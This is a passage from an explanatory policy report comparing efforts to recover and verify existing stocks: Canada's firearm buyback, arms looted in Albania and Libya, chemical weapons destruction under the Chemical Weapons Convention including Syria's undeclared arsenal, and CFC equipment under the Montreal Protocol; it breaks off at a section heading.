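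In June 2026 Public Safety Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026) put the number of guns "declared, collected, or destroyed" at over 142,000. That total includes declared guns that their owners may still have. The government had collected and destroyed about 12,000 guns in an earlier round for businesses. Businesses had since claimed compensation for another 61,900, and individuals had declared just over 68,000.

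Several provinces made collection harder. Alberta, Saskatchewan, Manitoba, Ontario and New Brunswick refused to administer the programme, according to Global News' *Canada launches compensation program for banned assault-style firearms* (2026). A trial run in Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, had brought in 25 guns against a target of 200. Alberta and Saskatchewan also passed laws that prevented the programme from operating there. PolySeSouvient (2026), a gun-control group, estimates that this left about 8,600 declared guns uncollected.

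PolySeSouvient gives October 2026 as the end of the scheme for individuals, but in mid-November the government still declined to tell Parliament how many guns it had collected, and promised results when the programme ended. Gunn Reid's *Ottawa won't say what its gun buyback has cost or collected* appeared in an outlet hostile to the scheme, but it quotes the official answer. The answer lists five local partners, which had agreed to take at most 12,836 guns in total. Owners outside Alberta and Saskatchewan had declared more than 60,000. Federal police and mobile units could also collect guns, so the programme as a whole could take more than the partners' limit.

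The two sides also disagree about how many guns the ban covers. The compensation budget of C$248.6 million could pay for 136,000 guns, at about C$1,830 each. News reports often compared the declarations with that number, which made the response look like about half, but it was not a count of the guns people had. Writing for a gun owners' group, Wilson (2026) complained in *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP* that the government's target had moved from 136,000 to 151,000 and then 155,000. Her group claims that the bans covered more than two million guns, which would put the response from individuals at about 3%.

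The government later gave Parliament its own estimate, which Juno News' *Liberal gun ‘buyback’ hits roadblock* reports as about 180,000 guns before the programme began, including 166,555 with individuals. By June individuals had declared 68,793, or 41% of their estimated total. The estimate leaves only about 13,400 guns for businesses, yet businesses had claimed for 74,073, more than five times as many. Businesses keep inventories, so their guns should have been easier to count. Unless the business estimate and the claims cover different things, the estimate for individuals may be badly wrong too.

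Canada has also extended its amnesty for owners, which was originally due to end in April 2022. Western Standard's *Less than half of banned ‘assault style’ firearms declared* lists extensions to October 2023, October 2025 and October 2026. In March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to the 2020 ban. The government then extended the amnesty again, until 90 days after the court's decision, which it expects in 2027. Owners can no longer claim compensation. Those who turned it down will be able to keep their guns if the court strikes down the ban, but will otherwise have 90 days to get rid of them.

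### What a buyback needs

Nobody can tell when a buyback is complete without knowing how many of the guns it covers existed at the start. Estimates of that number vary too much to rank the Australian, New Zealand and Canadian schemes by the share of guns they collected.

| Scheme | Guns | Estimated target stock | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1996–97 | 643,726 handed in | 0.8 to 1.6 million | 40% to 80% |
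| New Zealand, 2019 | 61,332 handed in or modified | 55,000 to 240,000 | 26% to over 100% |
| Canada, individuals, to June 2026 | 68,793 declared | 125,000 to 175,000 (government range) | 39% to 55% |
| New South Wales, November 2026 | 1,949 handed in | up to 274,000 | 0.7% |

Records also help police find the guns. Before 2019, New Zealanders needed a special endorsement on their licence to own a military-style semi-automatic, so the police had a list of these guns. The list was imperfect, with totals between 13,175 and 15,037, but by February 2020 owners had handed in 10,009 of the guns and the police were processing 4,211 more. That left only 817 to follow up, about 5% of the higher total. The police had no such list for the other prohibited guns. Australia's states agreed in 1996 to link their gun registers, but according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Progressing delivery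 of the National Firearms Register Program*, work on a national register began only in July 2024.

The state also has to stop new guns from entering circulation, or they will replace the ones it buys back. Australia's lack of gun factories and land borders made its ban on rapid-fire guns fairly easy to enforce. Canada has a long border with the United States, and many of its gun owners told government researchers in 2023 that the buyback was wasteful because it did nothing about smuggling. Canadians can also still buy the SKS, a semi-automatic rifle that PolySeSouvient describes as the model most used in the country's recent mass shootings and killings of police officers.

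Price is more delicate. An owner will not sell willingly for less than the gun is worth to him, so the state has to offer at least that much. But if it pays more than a new gun costs to make or import, people can produce guns in order to sell them to the state. The price therefore has to satisfy

value to the owner < price < cost of a new item

A ban on manufacture and import leaves a wide gap between the two limits on the buyback price, because it makes new guns expensive and risky to obtain. If anyone can make the item cheaply at home, there may be no workable price. New Zealand's police sensibly paid dealers, who could have profited from the scheme, only the wholesale or import price for their stock.

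Finally, owners have to believe that they will be penalized for keeping the item. This requires a state that can enforce its laws, which governments trying to collect weapons after a collapse often can't do. Even a strong state can weaken the threat by delaying prosecution. In 1997 Australia stopped paying and started prosecuting within a day, whereas Canada stopped taking claims more than a year before the earliest likely date for prosecutions. A farmer in New South Wales who expects the opposition to win the next election has a similar reason to keep a gun above the limit of ten.

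## Recovering looted army weapons in Albania and Libya

In Albania in 1997 and Libya in 2011, people emptied the army's depots while the state was collapsing. The weapons were stolen government property, so neither state owed the holders compensation, but both were too weak to scare many of them into returning the weapons. Albania had recovered about 40% of its looted weapons by 2005. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for Libya, where armed groups kept most of the stockpiles and foreign governments sent them more weapons.

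### Albania's empty depots

Several pyramid schemes collapsed in Albania and wiped out some US$1.5 billion of private savings, according to Humanitarian Practice Network's *Albania (May 1997)* (1997). In February 1997, mass protests backed by the political opposition turned into looting of military and police depots. The depots held large arms stocks that the communist government had built up before 1991. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe estimates in *Assisting National Authorities of the Republic of Albania to decrease the risk* that a significant part of these stocks reached civilians in less than a week.

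The Government of Albania's *Small Arms and Light Weapons, Their Ammunition and Explosives Control Strategy 2019–2024* puts the losses at 549,775 weapons and 839,310,038 rounds of ammunition. *Ready or Not?* (Hvidemose, Istrefi and colleagues, 2009), a study for the peacebuilding group Saferworld, uses a figure of 524,226 weapons. Steve Brown's *The Munitions Challenge in Albania* puts the number of weapons above 600,000.

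Fires probably explain part of the disagreement. Steve Brown counts some 16 ammunition storage areas that burned. A Small Arms Survey list, reproduced by GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva, includes 20 explosions at Albanian munitions sites in 1997 alone. Officials who later compared a depot's records with its remains would have struggled to tell whether missing items had been stolen or burned.

By June 2005 the government had recovered 222,918 weapons, or 40.5% of its estimate of the loss. It had recovered only 14% of the ammunition, some of which people had presumably fired. Hvidemose and colleagues count 201,365 weapons for roughly the same years, or 38% of their lower figure for the loss. Mugumya (2004), in *From Exchanging Weapons for Development to Security Sector Reform in Albania*, reports an estimate of one third, from before the second of Albania's amnesties had ended. All these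 percentages assume that every gun handed in was a looted one, but nobody knows how many illegal guns Albanians had before 1997.

### Amnesties and house calls

Parliament passed the first amnesty law in August 1998, almost a year and a half after the looting. The amnesty ran until 4 August 2002, and about 250 officials worked on collection. *'You Have Removed the Devil From Our Door'* (Faltas and Paes, 2003), an evaluation of UN collection projects in Albania, describes police going door to door to ask for weapons. People who said they had none could sign a form saying so. Shkelqim Sina, the UN project's weapons adviser, worried that some officers might prefer collecting signatures to carrying away grenades.

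Still, the police seem to have collected most of the weapons. In a 2002 poll of 569 Albanians, more than two thirds of those who had once had more weapons said the police had taken the ones they no longer had. About 13% said they had given them to the UN project.

The approaching deadline also helped. In July and the first days of August 2002, people in the project's areas handed in 31% more weapons than in the previous three months combined, and about three times as many explosives. Officials had promised to prosecute anyone who kept a looted weapon past the deadline. But a new government took office days before the deadline and soon disbanded the collection teams, and prosecutions did not noticeably increase.

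In March 2003 Albania's parliament passed a second amnesty, which lasted until 31 May 2005. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) had wanted prosecutions, with short local amnesties for communities that were ready to disarm. UNDP drafted the general amnesty instead because officials said parliament would accept nothing else. Faltas and Paes thought this made matters worse, since people who had kept stolen army weapons for eight years would come to see their impunity as normal.

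A third amnesty, from January to April 2017, brought in 1,603 guns by the government's count. SEESAC, the regional arms control centre, reports that 1,863 weapons had been surrendered by March, and records no voluntary surrenders between 2012 and 2016. *Turning the Page* (Holtom, Smith and Rynn, 2005) had reported an estimate of 200,000 illegal weapons still in civilian hands. Both 2017 figures are less than 1% of that estimate.

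### Roads instead of cash

Albania's government originally asked the UN to help with a buyback. A UN mission visited in June 1998 and advised against it. Paying for so many weapons would have been expensive and might have caused inflation in a fragile economy, and donors did not want to reward people for breaking the law. The mission proposed offering communities public works in exchange for weapons.

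The UN tried this first in Gramsh, a district in central Albania. Residents could choose between better roads, street lighting and telephone lines, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. At first, people threw boxes of ammunition out of third-floor windows and sent children to the collection points with guns and unexploded shells. NATO specialists then introduced safer procedures. The project collected 5,981 weapons, well short of its goal of 10,000.

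A family that keeps its guns benefits from a new road as much as one that hands them in, so a collective reward only works if neighbours press one another to disarm. This did not always happen when the UN extended the scheme to the districts of Elbasan and Dibra. One village in Dibra surrendered no weapons and got a road anyway, because the project counted weapons the police had confiscated there.

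In 2002 UNDP therefore made communities compete in five of Albania's twelve prefectures, the regions above the districts. Only the winners would get a project, and this formula decided who they were:

score = weapons collected × (weapons collected / number of families)

A village of 100 families that handed in 40 weapons would score 16. A town of 1,000 families would score only 14.4 for 120 weapons, so a small place could win with a serious effort. Many competitors did not know the formula, however. Faltas and Paes had expected the losers to be resentful but found little sign of it. They compared the costs of the three programmes using UNDP's figures:

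| Programme | Months of collection | Weapons | Total cost | Cost per weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gramsh, 1998–2000 | 7 | 5,981 | $1.24 million | $207 |
| Elbasan and Dibra, 2000–01 | 20 | 5,700 | $3.18 million | $557 |
| Competition, 2002–04 | 6 | about 8,500 (estimate) | $3.43 million | $404 |

Much of the money bought roads, schools and water pipes that people needed anyway, so the cost per weapon makes the programmes look worse than they were. But the number of weapons collected overstates their success, because the competition accepted air guns, rusted rifles and even spare barrels. Faltas and Paes suspected that up to half of what it counted was largely irrelevant to public safety. Hardly anyone gave up a pistol, the most useful gun for crime or self-defence.

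The rewards may also have added little. A box of working grenades counted in the competition only to break a tie, yet people handed in about 49,000 explosive items and 1.2 million bullets. In the seven prefectures outside the competition, police collected similar amounts without offering rewards. The project's publicity probably reached those areas too, so the comparison understates the project's effect. But all three programmes together collected only about 20,000 weapons, roughly 9% of the government's total.

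Faltas and Paes concluded that such rewards attract only weapons that people are nearly ready to give up. A poor farmer who could sell a gun for $250, or who thought his family needed it, would not exchange it for a village school. They also estimated that collecting the remaining weapons, roughly 200,000, at about $400 each would cost $80 million, which they did not expect donors to pay.

Not all the collected weapons were destroyed. The police passed them to the army, which tried to sell those it did not need. An army officer told Faltas and Paes that 150,000 small arms had gone to the state's arms trading company, though he did not say when. Such sales could move guns from Albania to other countries.

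### Leakage to Kosovo and beyond

The war in Kosovo created a market for the looted weapons just across the border. Traffickers moved a considerable share of them through the northern prefectures of Shkodra and Kukes to ethnic Albanians there, and later supplied ethnic Albanians in Macedonia. Faltas and Paes also mention overseas markets and the port of Vlora, a well-known smuggling point.

Nobody seems to have counted these exports, but subtraction gives a rough idea of their possible size. If Albanians looted 549,775 weapons, the state recovered 222,918 and civilians still had 200,000 in 2005, about 127,000 are unaccounted for. Some of those rusted, broke or burned, so fewer would have left the country. The remainder also depends on the 200,000, which is a loose estimate and may include guns that people owned before the looting.

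The weapons were no easier to collect abroad. Hvidemose and colleagues report that a collection in Kosovo recovered 155 weapons in 2003, out of an estimated 317,000 illegal ones. Macedonia collected 7,571 in 2003 and 2004, when between 100,000 and 450,000 were in circulation. Many of these guns did not come from Albania. IWPR's *Armed to the Teeth* describes looting of military stores across the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s, before the Albanian weapons arrived.

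Criminals kept using the looted weapons that stayed in Albania. In April 2021 police found 18 sites in Tirana where a group stored and modified military weapons. Some of these weapons were probably new imports, but the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Unburying guns from Albania's past* traces most of them to the 1997 looting. It also reports a belief that looted guns were used in the vast majority of organised-crime killings since then, but its only source is an interview with one journalist, and there are no official statistics.

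### Libya's missing missiles

The most urgent concern in Libya was shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, which can bring down an airliner. Andrew Shapiro, the American official in charge of the recovery effort, estimated that Muammar Gaddafi had about 20,000 of them before the revolt began in February 2011.

Help reached Libya sooner than it had reached Albania. By June, two mine-clearance organisations with American funding were surveying depots in rebel territory. WBUR (2011) reported that they found almost all the depots looted and very few inventories. Opposition fighters had taken nearly everything useful in the first weeks of the war. In August the State Department sent a missile specialist to Benghazi to arrange a recovery programme with the rebels' transitional council.

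By February 2012 the teams had secured about 5,000 missiles and components. Government Executive's *Long haul for U.S. to secure weapons stockpiles in Libya* (2012) reports that they had also destroyed them, but VOA, the US government's broadcaster, says only that they had identified, recovered and secured them. The figure includes components, so the teams had found at most a quarter of the original missiles.

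NATO aircraft had destroyed thousands more missiles, according to Shapiro, but nobody could count the ones buried under bombed bunkers. He admitted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On the Hunt for MANPADS in Libya* that the United States did not know how many were missing and probably never would. Some of the missing missiles will have become useless as their batteries decayed.

UN investigators then began to find Libyan weapons abroad. AP's *UN panel* covers a 2013 report by experts monitoring the UN arms embargo, who warned that weapons were spreading at "an alarming rate", including to Syria and the Gaza Strip. According to RFE/RL, the report also listed Mali as a destination. The proven and suspected cases involved more than 12 countries.

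A year later the experts had documented transfers of portable missiles to terrorist groups in Mali and Tunisia, according to AP's *UN experts say Libyan arms are fueling conflicts*. They had also traced missiles to Chad, Lebanon and possibly the Central African Republic. Reuters (2014) reported that Libyan weapons had reached at least 14 countries, but AP reported only that the experts were investigating alleged transfers to 14.

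### Why Libya's armed groups kept their weapons

In 2014 Libya's government was still struggling to control dozens of militias that had helped overthrow Gaddafi. The UN experts found that armed groups outside the state controlled most of the country's stockpiles. A weapons collector in Libya would have had to persuade commanders whose power depended on their weapons, whereas collectors in Albania usually had to persuade a family or a village.

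Two rival militias might both be safer if neither had heavy weapons. But the first to disarm would be vulnerable until the other did the same, and a weak government could not guarantee that the other would. Faltas and Paes warn more generally that collecting weapons can reduce security if it upsets the balance between rivals.

Buying weapons back from Libya's militias would have been difficult. The price would have had to compensate a militia for the risk of losing its next battle, and it would have risen as the militia's rivals acquired more weapons. American officials refused to confirm rumours in 2011 that they wanted to buy missiles back, according to *US has found 5,000 missiles in Libya*.

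By 2019 many of these groups had joined either the internationally recognised government in Tripoli or the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2019) found that both sides were receiving weapons and fighters from abroad in breach of the embargo. Collecting weapons from one side would then have helped the other to win.

### Speed, security and borders

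Speed does not explain the difference in recovery between Albania and Libya, although recovery is commonly said to depend on acting quickly, restoring security and closing the borders. American-funded teams were at work in Libya about four months after the revolt began, while Albania took more than a year to pass its first amnesty law. In both countries, looters reached the depots before outsiders could. Guarding the depots during the first week would probably have achieved more than any later programme. The delay in Albania still did harm, because traffickers had time to supply the Kosovo war before most of the collection programmes began.

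There is more evidence that security mattered. In the 2002 poll, Albanians who kept a weapon most often did so to protect themselves and their families, and those who had given one up often said they no longer needed it. In Lezhe, where only 4% considered local security good, an exceptional 36% said they had a weapon at home, while most people elsewhere said they had none. But in Kukes, where people felt just as unsafe, 95% thought nobody should have arms, and fear of the police was the most common reason for handing weapons in. Enforcement may therefore partly offset the effect of insecurity.

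Lezhe and Kukes each had only about 50 respondents, and the poll began weeks after the amnesty had expired, when anyone who reported having a gun was admitting to a crime. Still, the results fit the contrast with Libya. Albania was becoming calmer, and a senior politician told Faltas and Paes in 2003 that the country no longer had political militias, while Libya's militias went back to war. Two countries are too few to separate the effect of security from that of their other differences, including whether households or armed groups held the weapons.

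Exports across the open border to Kosovo reduced the number of weapons in Albania, but they also gave people a reason to sell their guns rather than surrender them. After the export boom, villagers without criminal connections found it harder to sell, and Faltas and Paes thought this probably made some of them more willing to give up their weapons. More recently, guns have also moved the other way. In Telegrafi's *Goditja e trafikut të armëve nga Kosova* (2026), Albania's police chief praises operations in 2025 and early 2026 against traffickers bringing guns in from Kosovo.

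Zaptia (2018), in *Libyan militias continue to benefit from external weapons support*, reported UN findings that military equipment was still leaving Libya for neighbouring countries while foreign supporters equipped armed groups inside it. Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026) summarises the latest UN findings, which cover October 2024 to February 2026. The experts found continuous breaches of the arms embargo and named Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Türkiye among the states responsible. Because so many weapons were coming in, recovering every weapon looted in 2011 would not have disarmed the country.

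## Declared chemical weapons and their verified destruction

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, relies on member governments to declare their own chemical weapons, whereas the authorities in Albania and Libya had to recover weapons from people who were hiding them. Each government destroys the weapons it has declared while international inspectors watch. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all their declared weapons, a total of 72,304 tonnes. But Syria's government had left part of its arsenal out of its declaration, and the inspectors could not prove this until a new government let them in.

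### From declaration to certificate

A government must declare its chemical weapons within 30 days of joining the treaty, according to *Information About the Convention*, a guide from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. The declaration goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which employs the inspectors. OPCW's *A. Declarations*, the part of the treaty's annex that governs destruction, requires the total quantity of each chemical, the coordinates of every store and a plan of its bunkers. For each type of munition, the government must also give the calibre, the number of items and the weight of chemical in each. Empty shells designed for chemicals also count as chemical weapons.

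Once a government has declared a chemical weapon, it may move the weapon out of storage only to destroy it. Inspectors promptly check the store against the declaration. They identify the chemicals, count the munitions and attach seals that would show whether anything was removed during the count. They also choose which items to examine. If they want a sample from a particular shell, they can attach a tag that reveals attempted tampering. They can return at 48 hours' notice, and the government cannot predict when.

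The treaty set deadlines for destroying the most dangerous weapons, which include those filled with nerve agents or mustard agent:

| Deadline | Minimum share destroyed |
|---|---|
| April 2000 | 1% |
| April 2002 | 20% |
| April 2004 | 45% |
| April 2007 | 100% |

The low first target gave governments time to build and test their plants. Because the targets were percentages, rivals would also disarm in step, and neither would have to give up its whole arsenal while the other kept most of its own. If one country starts with 40,000 tonnes and another with 30,000, the gap between them shrinks from 10,000 tonnes to 5,500 when each has destroyed 45%, and to zero when both have finished.

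Destruction has to be essentially irreversible, and the treaty forbids dumping weapons in water, burying them or burning them in open pits. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, in a copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, requires the government to give inspectors at least four hours' notice of each shipment to the destruction plant, including the types and quantities on board. Inspectors check the shipment when it arrives, so they should notice if a shell has disappeared on the way. They have access to the plant for as long as it is destroying weapons, and can check what goes in, watch the process, have samples of the product analysed and confirm that workers have destroyed the metal parts.

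Within 30 days of finishing, the government must certify that it has destroyed all its chemical weapons, according to OPCW's *Article IV*. The inspectors can vouch for only part of that claim:

remaining stock = (declared − destroyed) + undeclared

Inspectors can verify that a government has destroyed all the chemical weapons it declared, but they depend largely on its honesty about whether it declared them all. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a short-notice inspection of any facility on the other's territory, according to Lagen.nu, a Swedish legal database. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

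### Who owned the weapons

Eight governments declared the 72,304 tonnes, according to NACWC. *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023) puts Russia's share at roughly 40,000 tonnes and the American share at nearly 30,000. Together they owned about 95% of the total. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes and India about 1,000. The others were South Korea, Iraq, Libya and Albania.

Governments that declared chemical weapons received no compensation, unlike gun owners in a buyback. The treaty requires the owner to pay for destruction and, as a rule, for inspections. The American programme cost roughly $40 billion, or more than $1 million per ton of chemical agent.

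### Incineration and neutralisation

The US Army burned the weapons at most of its sites. Incineration can deal with the chemical, the explosive and the contaminated metal in one plant, but people living nearby worried about what might escape through the chimney. Congress responded by requiring the Defense Department to look for alternatives.

The main alternative was neutralisation, which breaks the chemical down with water or an alkaline solution at a much lower temperature. Staff can test the resulting liquid before it leaves the plant, but it is hazardous waste and needs further treatment. At Pueblo, Colorado, operators treated it with bacteria. They destroyed some munitions there by explosion instead of neutralisation.

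Costs per ton were higher at the two sites that switched to neutralisation, but the comparison is unfair because both sites held fairly small stocks and also bore the cost of years of delay. Safety was not the only reason people opposed incineration. Craig Williams, who led a citizens' commission at Blue Grass, Kentucky, told Rozei that the military had chosen incineration "with no public input". People may have accepted neutralisation partly because they had a say in choosing it.

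### Why ten years became twenty-six

The United States began destroying its chemical weapons before the treaty existed. Congress ordered the destruction of the stockpile in 1986, and work began in 1990 on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. The US Department of War's *US Completes Chemical Weapons Stockpile Destruction Operations* records that the army had finished there and at six mainland sites by 2012. The two remaining sites, Pueblo and Blue Grass, held a total of about 3,100 tons, roughly a tenth of the original stockpile, and destroying these weapons took until 2023.

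Most of the delay came before the plants opened. Pueblo started destroying weapons in March 2015 and Blue Grass in June 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect. Blue Grass then finished in only four years. The local dispute over incineration had forced the army to test new methods and design new plants. Congress had also barred it from moving chemical weapons across state lines, so it could not send these two stocks to a working incinerator elsewhere.

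The weapons were slow to process. Pueblo had more than 780,000 artillery and mortar projectiles, each holding about three kilograms of mustard agent. Many of the munitions at the two sites also contained explosives, so operators could not simply put them in a furnace or tank.

Russia began destroying its weapons late, when it was short of money, and finished in September 2017. Russia and the United States both missed the original deadline of April 2007 and the latest extended deadline the treaty allows, April 2012. In 2011 the treaty's members let the late owners continue under closer reporting. Rozei describes the American deadline of 30 September 2023 as the result of two five-year extensions, but two such extensions would have ended in 2017.

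On 7 July 2023, more than two months before the revised deadline, workers at Blue Grass destroyed the last declared munition, an M55 rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin. American officials had worried that Iran, Syria and Russia would use the delays as evidence of hypocrisy. But the weapons awaiting destruction had stayed in known stores under inspection, so the delay was much less dangerous than concealment would have been.

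### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. American intelligence estimated that the attack killed more than 1,000 people and blamed the government of Bashar al-Assad, which denied responsibility. Infobae's *Siria comenzó a destruir armas químicas del régimen de Bashar al Asad* (2026) reports that Assad agreed to give up his chemical weapons under pressure from Russia and the United States, while Washington and its allies threatened air strikes.

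Assad's government listed 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026). In 2014 other countries helped ship the declared chemicals abroad, where specialists destroyed them. But the inspectors could not confirm that the list was complete. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that by 2026 they had raised 26 questions about it and resolved only seven. The other 19 may involve substantial quantities of chemical agents and munitions.

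OPCW investigators also found that Assad's forces had kept using chemical weapons, including sarin in 2017, three years after the declared chemicals had left Syria. In 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, but this did not get inspectors into the sites Syria had left out of its declaration.

The 2013 deal failed to eliminate Syria's whole stock, but it was still worth having. It removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from a country at war, where Assad's forces could have used them or armed groups could have seized them.

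After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government gave inspectors much better access. In October 2025 the UK government said inspectors had found evidence of a highly toxic nerve agent at an undeclared site. A few months later, the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reported that more than 100 undeclared sites might have been involved in the programme. The Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* records that the OPCW evacuated its team on 17 March 2026, after the American and Israeli war against Iran began.

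The inspectors were back in Syria by May, when they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's delegation counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria finds remnants of Assad’s chemical weapons*. The surface-to-surface munitions resembled the weapons used in Ghouta. In June the government added a production plant, a nerve-agent ingredient, empty munitions and two storage sites to its original declaration. The following month, Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reported that Syria had regained its vote in the watchdog.

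In August the inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, all of them empty. This was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. The OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, told members on 24 November that her staff had since found what they believed was equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Ibrahim (2026) covered her speech for Syria's state news agency in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*. A Syrian minister told the same conference that his government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

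Russia, a long-time ally of Assad, disputes what this evidence proves. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reports that Russia's UN ambassador accused the OPCW of politicising the investigation and dragging it out for more than a decade. Syria's new rulers do have an interest in exposing the old ones, but the OPCW's inspectors confirmed that there were undeclared munitions, so their doubts about the 2013 list were justified. The munitions do not show who ordered particular attacks.

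After Assad fell, Israel bombed the remaining weapons. Its foreign minister said the aim was to keep them from "radicals". The strikes may have destroyed some weapons faster than inspectors could have, but Defence24 points out that an air strike can scatter chemicals and destroy the records that show what a site contained. NATO's bombing of missile stores in Libya had caused a similar problem.

### Other weapons missing from the lists

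Libya also hid part of its stock when it joined the treaty in 2004 under Muammar Gaddafi. In 2011, while people were looting the country's conventional arsenals, Gaddafi's opponents found undeclared artillery shells filled with mustard agent. The new authorities reported the shells to the OPCW and had destroyed them by early 2014.

Albania's omission looks more like forgetfulness. The country had belonged to the treaty for years when officials found about 16 tonnes of chemical agent in old bunkers. The government declared the find in 2003, and in 2007 Albania became the first country to finish destroying its declared stock. The treaty requires governments to report, secure and destroy any weapons they discover later. An honest government can therefore correct its declaration without leaving the treaty, but only if it can find the weapons it missed.

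Weapons abandoned abroad are harder to find than stored ones. At the end of the Second World War, Japanese forces left large numbers of chemical munitions in China, many of them buried or thrown into rivers. Japan has accepted responsibility for destroying them, and its teams are still digging them up. Nobody has a reliable total, and estimates range from hundreds of thousands to two million. The munitions have rusted, so moving them can be more dangerous than moving well-kept ones.

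The treaty also lets governments leave undeclared any chemical weapons that were buried on their own territory before 1977 and remain buried, or that were dumped at sea before 1985. This form of grandfathering probably exists because digging or dredging up every old shell would be very expensive and sometimes riskier than leaving it alone.

The 72,304 tonnes also exclude anything held by countries outside the treaty, which in 2023 were Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. These countries do not necessarily have chemical weapons, but they need not declare any or admit inspectors. The total may miss weapons held by members too, since Rozei reports accusations that Russia kept secret stocks.

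### What remains after the weapons are gone

Former weapons chemists still remember their work after the weapons are destroyed, and anyone with a copy of a production method can share it. Production methods, unlike munitions, are therefore a copyable stock in the sense used for files. A country that has destroyed every weapon could use them to make more. The OPCW (2023) named preventing the re-emergence of chemical weapons as a continuing priority and listed artificial intelligence among the developments that could make prevention harder.

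The treaty deals with this mainly by controlling ingredients, because a recipe is useless without them. Its definition of a precursor covers any chemical that reacts at any stage in the production of a toxic one. The treaty cannot ban every precursor, because industry needs many for ordinary products. According to UK government guidance (2016), the treaty sorts the chemicals it monitors into three lists, or schedules, based on their commercial use and their relevance to chemical warfare. Members also restrict the sale of certain chemicals to countries outside the treaty.

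Companies that make or use the listed chemicals declare their activity, and inspectors visit a selection of plants each year to check these declarations. According to the UK guidance, the visits are meant to build confidence and deter cheating. The rules are stricter for weapons factories, which owners must destroy or convert to peaceful use under inspection.

These controls are weaker than verified destruction. Inspectors can confirm that a shell no longer exists, but a chemical plant that passes inspection this year could be used for something else next year, so inspections have to continue indefinitely. Small or secret producers may also avoid declaring anything. Investigators found that Islamic State, an armed group that no treaty could oblige to submit a declaration, had used sulphur mustard in Syria.

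Stocks of ingredients can also escape the controls. The material recovered in Syria in 2026 included hexamine and raw ingredients for sarin. Hexamine is linked to Syria's sarin production, but it is also used in fuel tablets for camping stoves. It is much stronger evidence of a weapons programme when found beside chemical bombs than when found in a shop. Inspectors therefore need to know who has a chemical and what else they have, as well as how much there is.

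### Why inspectors could verify the destruction

Only eight governments declared stocks, compared with the many thousands of owners in a gun buyback, so the OPCW could negotiate with each government and station staff at its plants. One uncooperative government matters more when there are few owners, but inspectors at least know whom to ask.

The size of the stockpiles also helped. Tens of thousands of tonnes of chemicals fill bunkers and need guards, maintenance and trucks. A government can hide a few dozen bombs, as Syria did, but it would struggle to remove a large part of a sealed and inspected store without leaving signs. Counting destroyed shells is meaningful because each shell is a separate object that the owner cannot restore from another.

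Chemical weapons leave residues that a laboratory can test. At a destruction plant, samples can show whether the agent has broken down. Residues can also expose past activity at a site its owner never declared, which is one reason inspectors could learn something from Syrian sites after years of secrecy. They are less useful for measuring quantity, because a trace of nerve agent on a wall does not show how many tonnes the room once held.

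Verified destruction does not work well without the owner's consent. Assad let inspectors count and remove the weapons he had declared but kept other sites from them, and in eleven years they could not determine how much he had hidden. They made most of their progress after a new government with little reason to protect his secrets opened the sites and handed over the files.

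## Existing CFC equipment under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) but let owners keep using equipment that already contained them. CFCs, gases that cooled refrigerators and filled the bubbles in insulating foam, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. By 2026 countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. But the old equipment kept leaking, and its remaining CFCs could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years.

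### Production, consumption and use

The treaty limits how much of each chemical a country may produce and "consume". Consumption has an unusual meaning here:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The Montreal Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes of a CFC, imports 20 and exports 30 has therefore consumed 90 tonnes, even if all 90 are still in a warehouse. Running an old refrigerator for another ten years does not count as consumption. Under the definitions in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 1*, the gas inside a manufactured product is not a controlled substance. The Ozone Secretariat's copy of the original text has the same exclusion.

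The Montreal Protocol does not count recycled CFCs as production. A technician can drain a scrapped air conditioner, clean the CFC and use it to refill another machine, even in a country whose limit on new CFCs is zero. Countries may also subtract from their production whatever they destroy by an approved method. In principle, a country that destroys ten tonnes of a chemical can therefore make another ten without exceeding its limit.

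Controlling production suited the early uses of CFCs. In the 1970s most of the gas escaped from spray cans, solvents and spray foam soon after it was made, so ending production would have ended most emissions within a year or two. As those uses disappeared, more of the gas went into equipment designed to hold it. By the 1990s up to 90% of new CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two main types, was going into these stores, known as banks. According to the MIT news release *Emissions of several ozone-depleting chemicals are larger than expected* (Chu, 2020), policymakers let the banks remain because earlier analyses had suggested they were too small to matter much.

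Enforcement was probably a consideration too. Governments could monitor a limited number of chemical plants, but the existing CFCs were spread in small amounts across millions of homes and shops. A ban on using them would have required people to throw away working refrigerators, and many would have ignored it.

### How the old equipment retired

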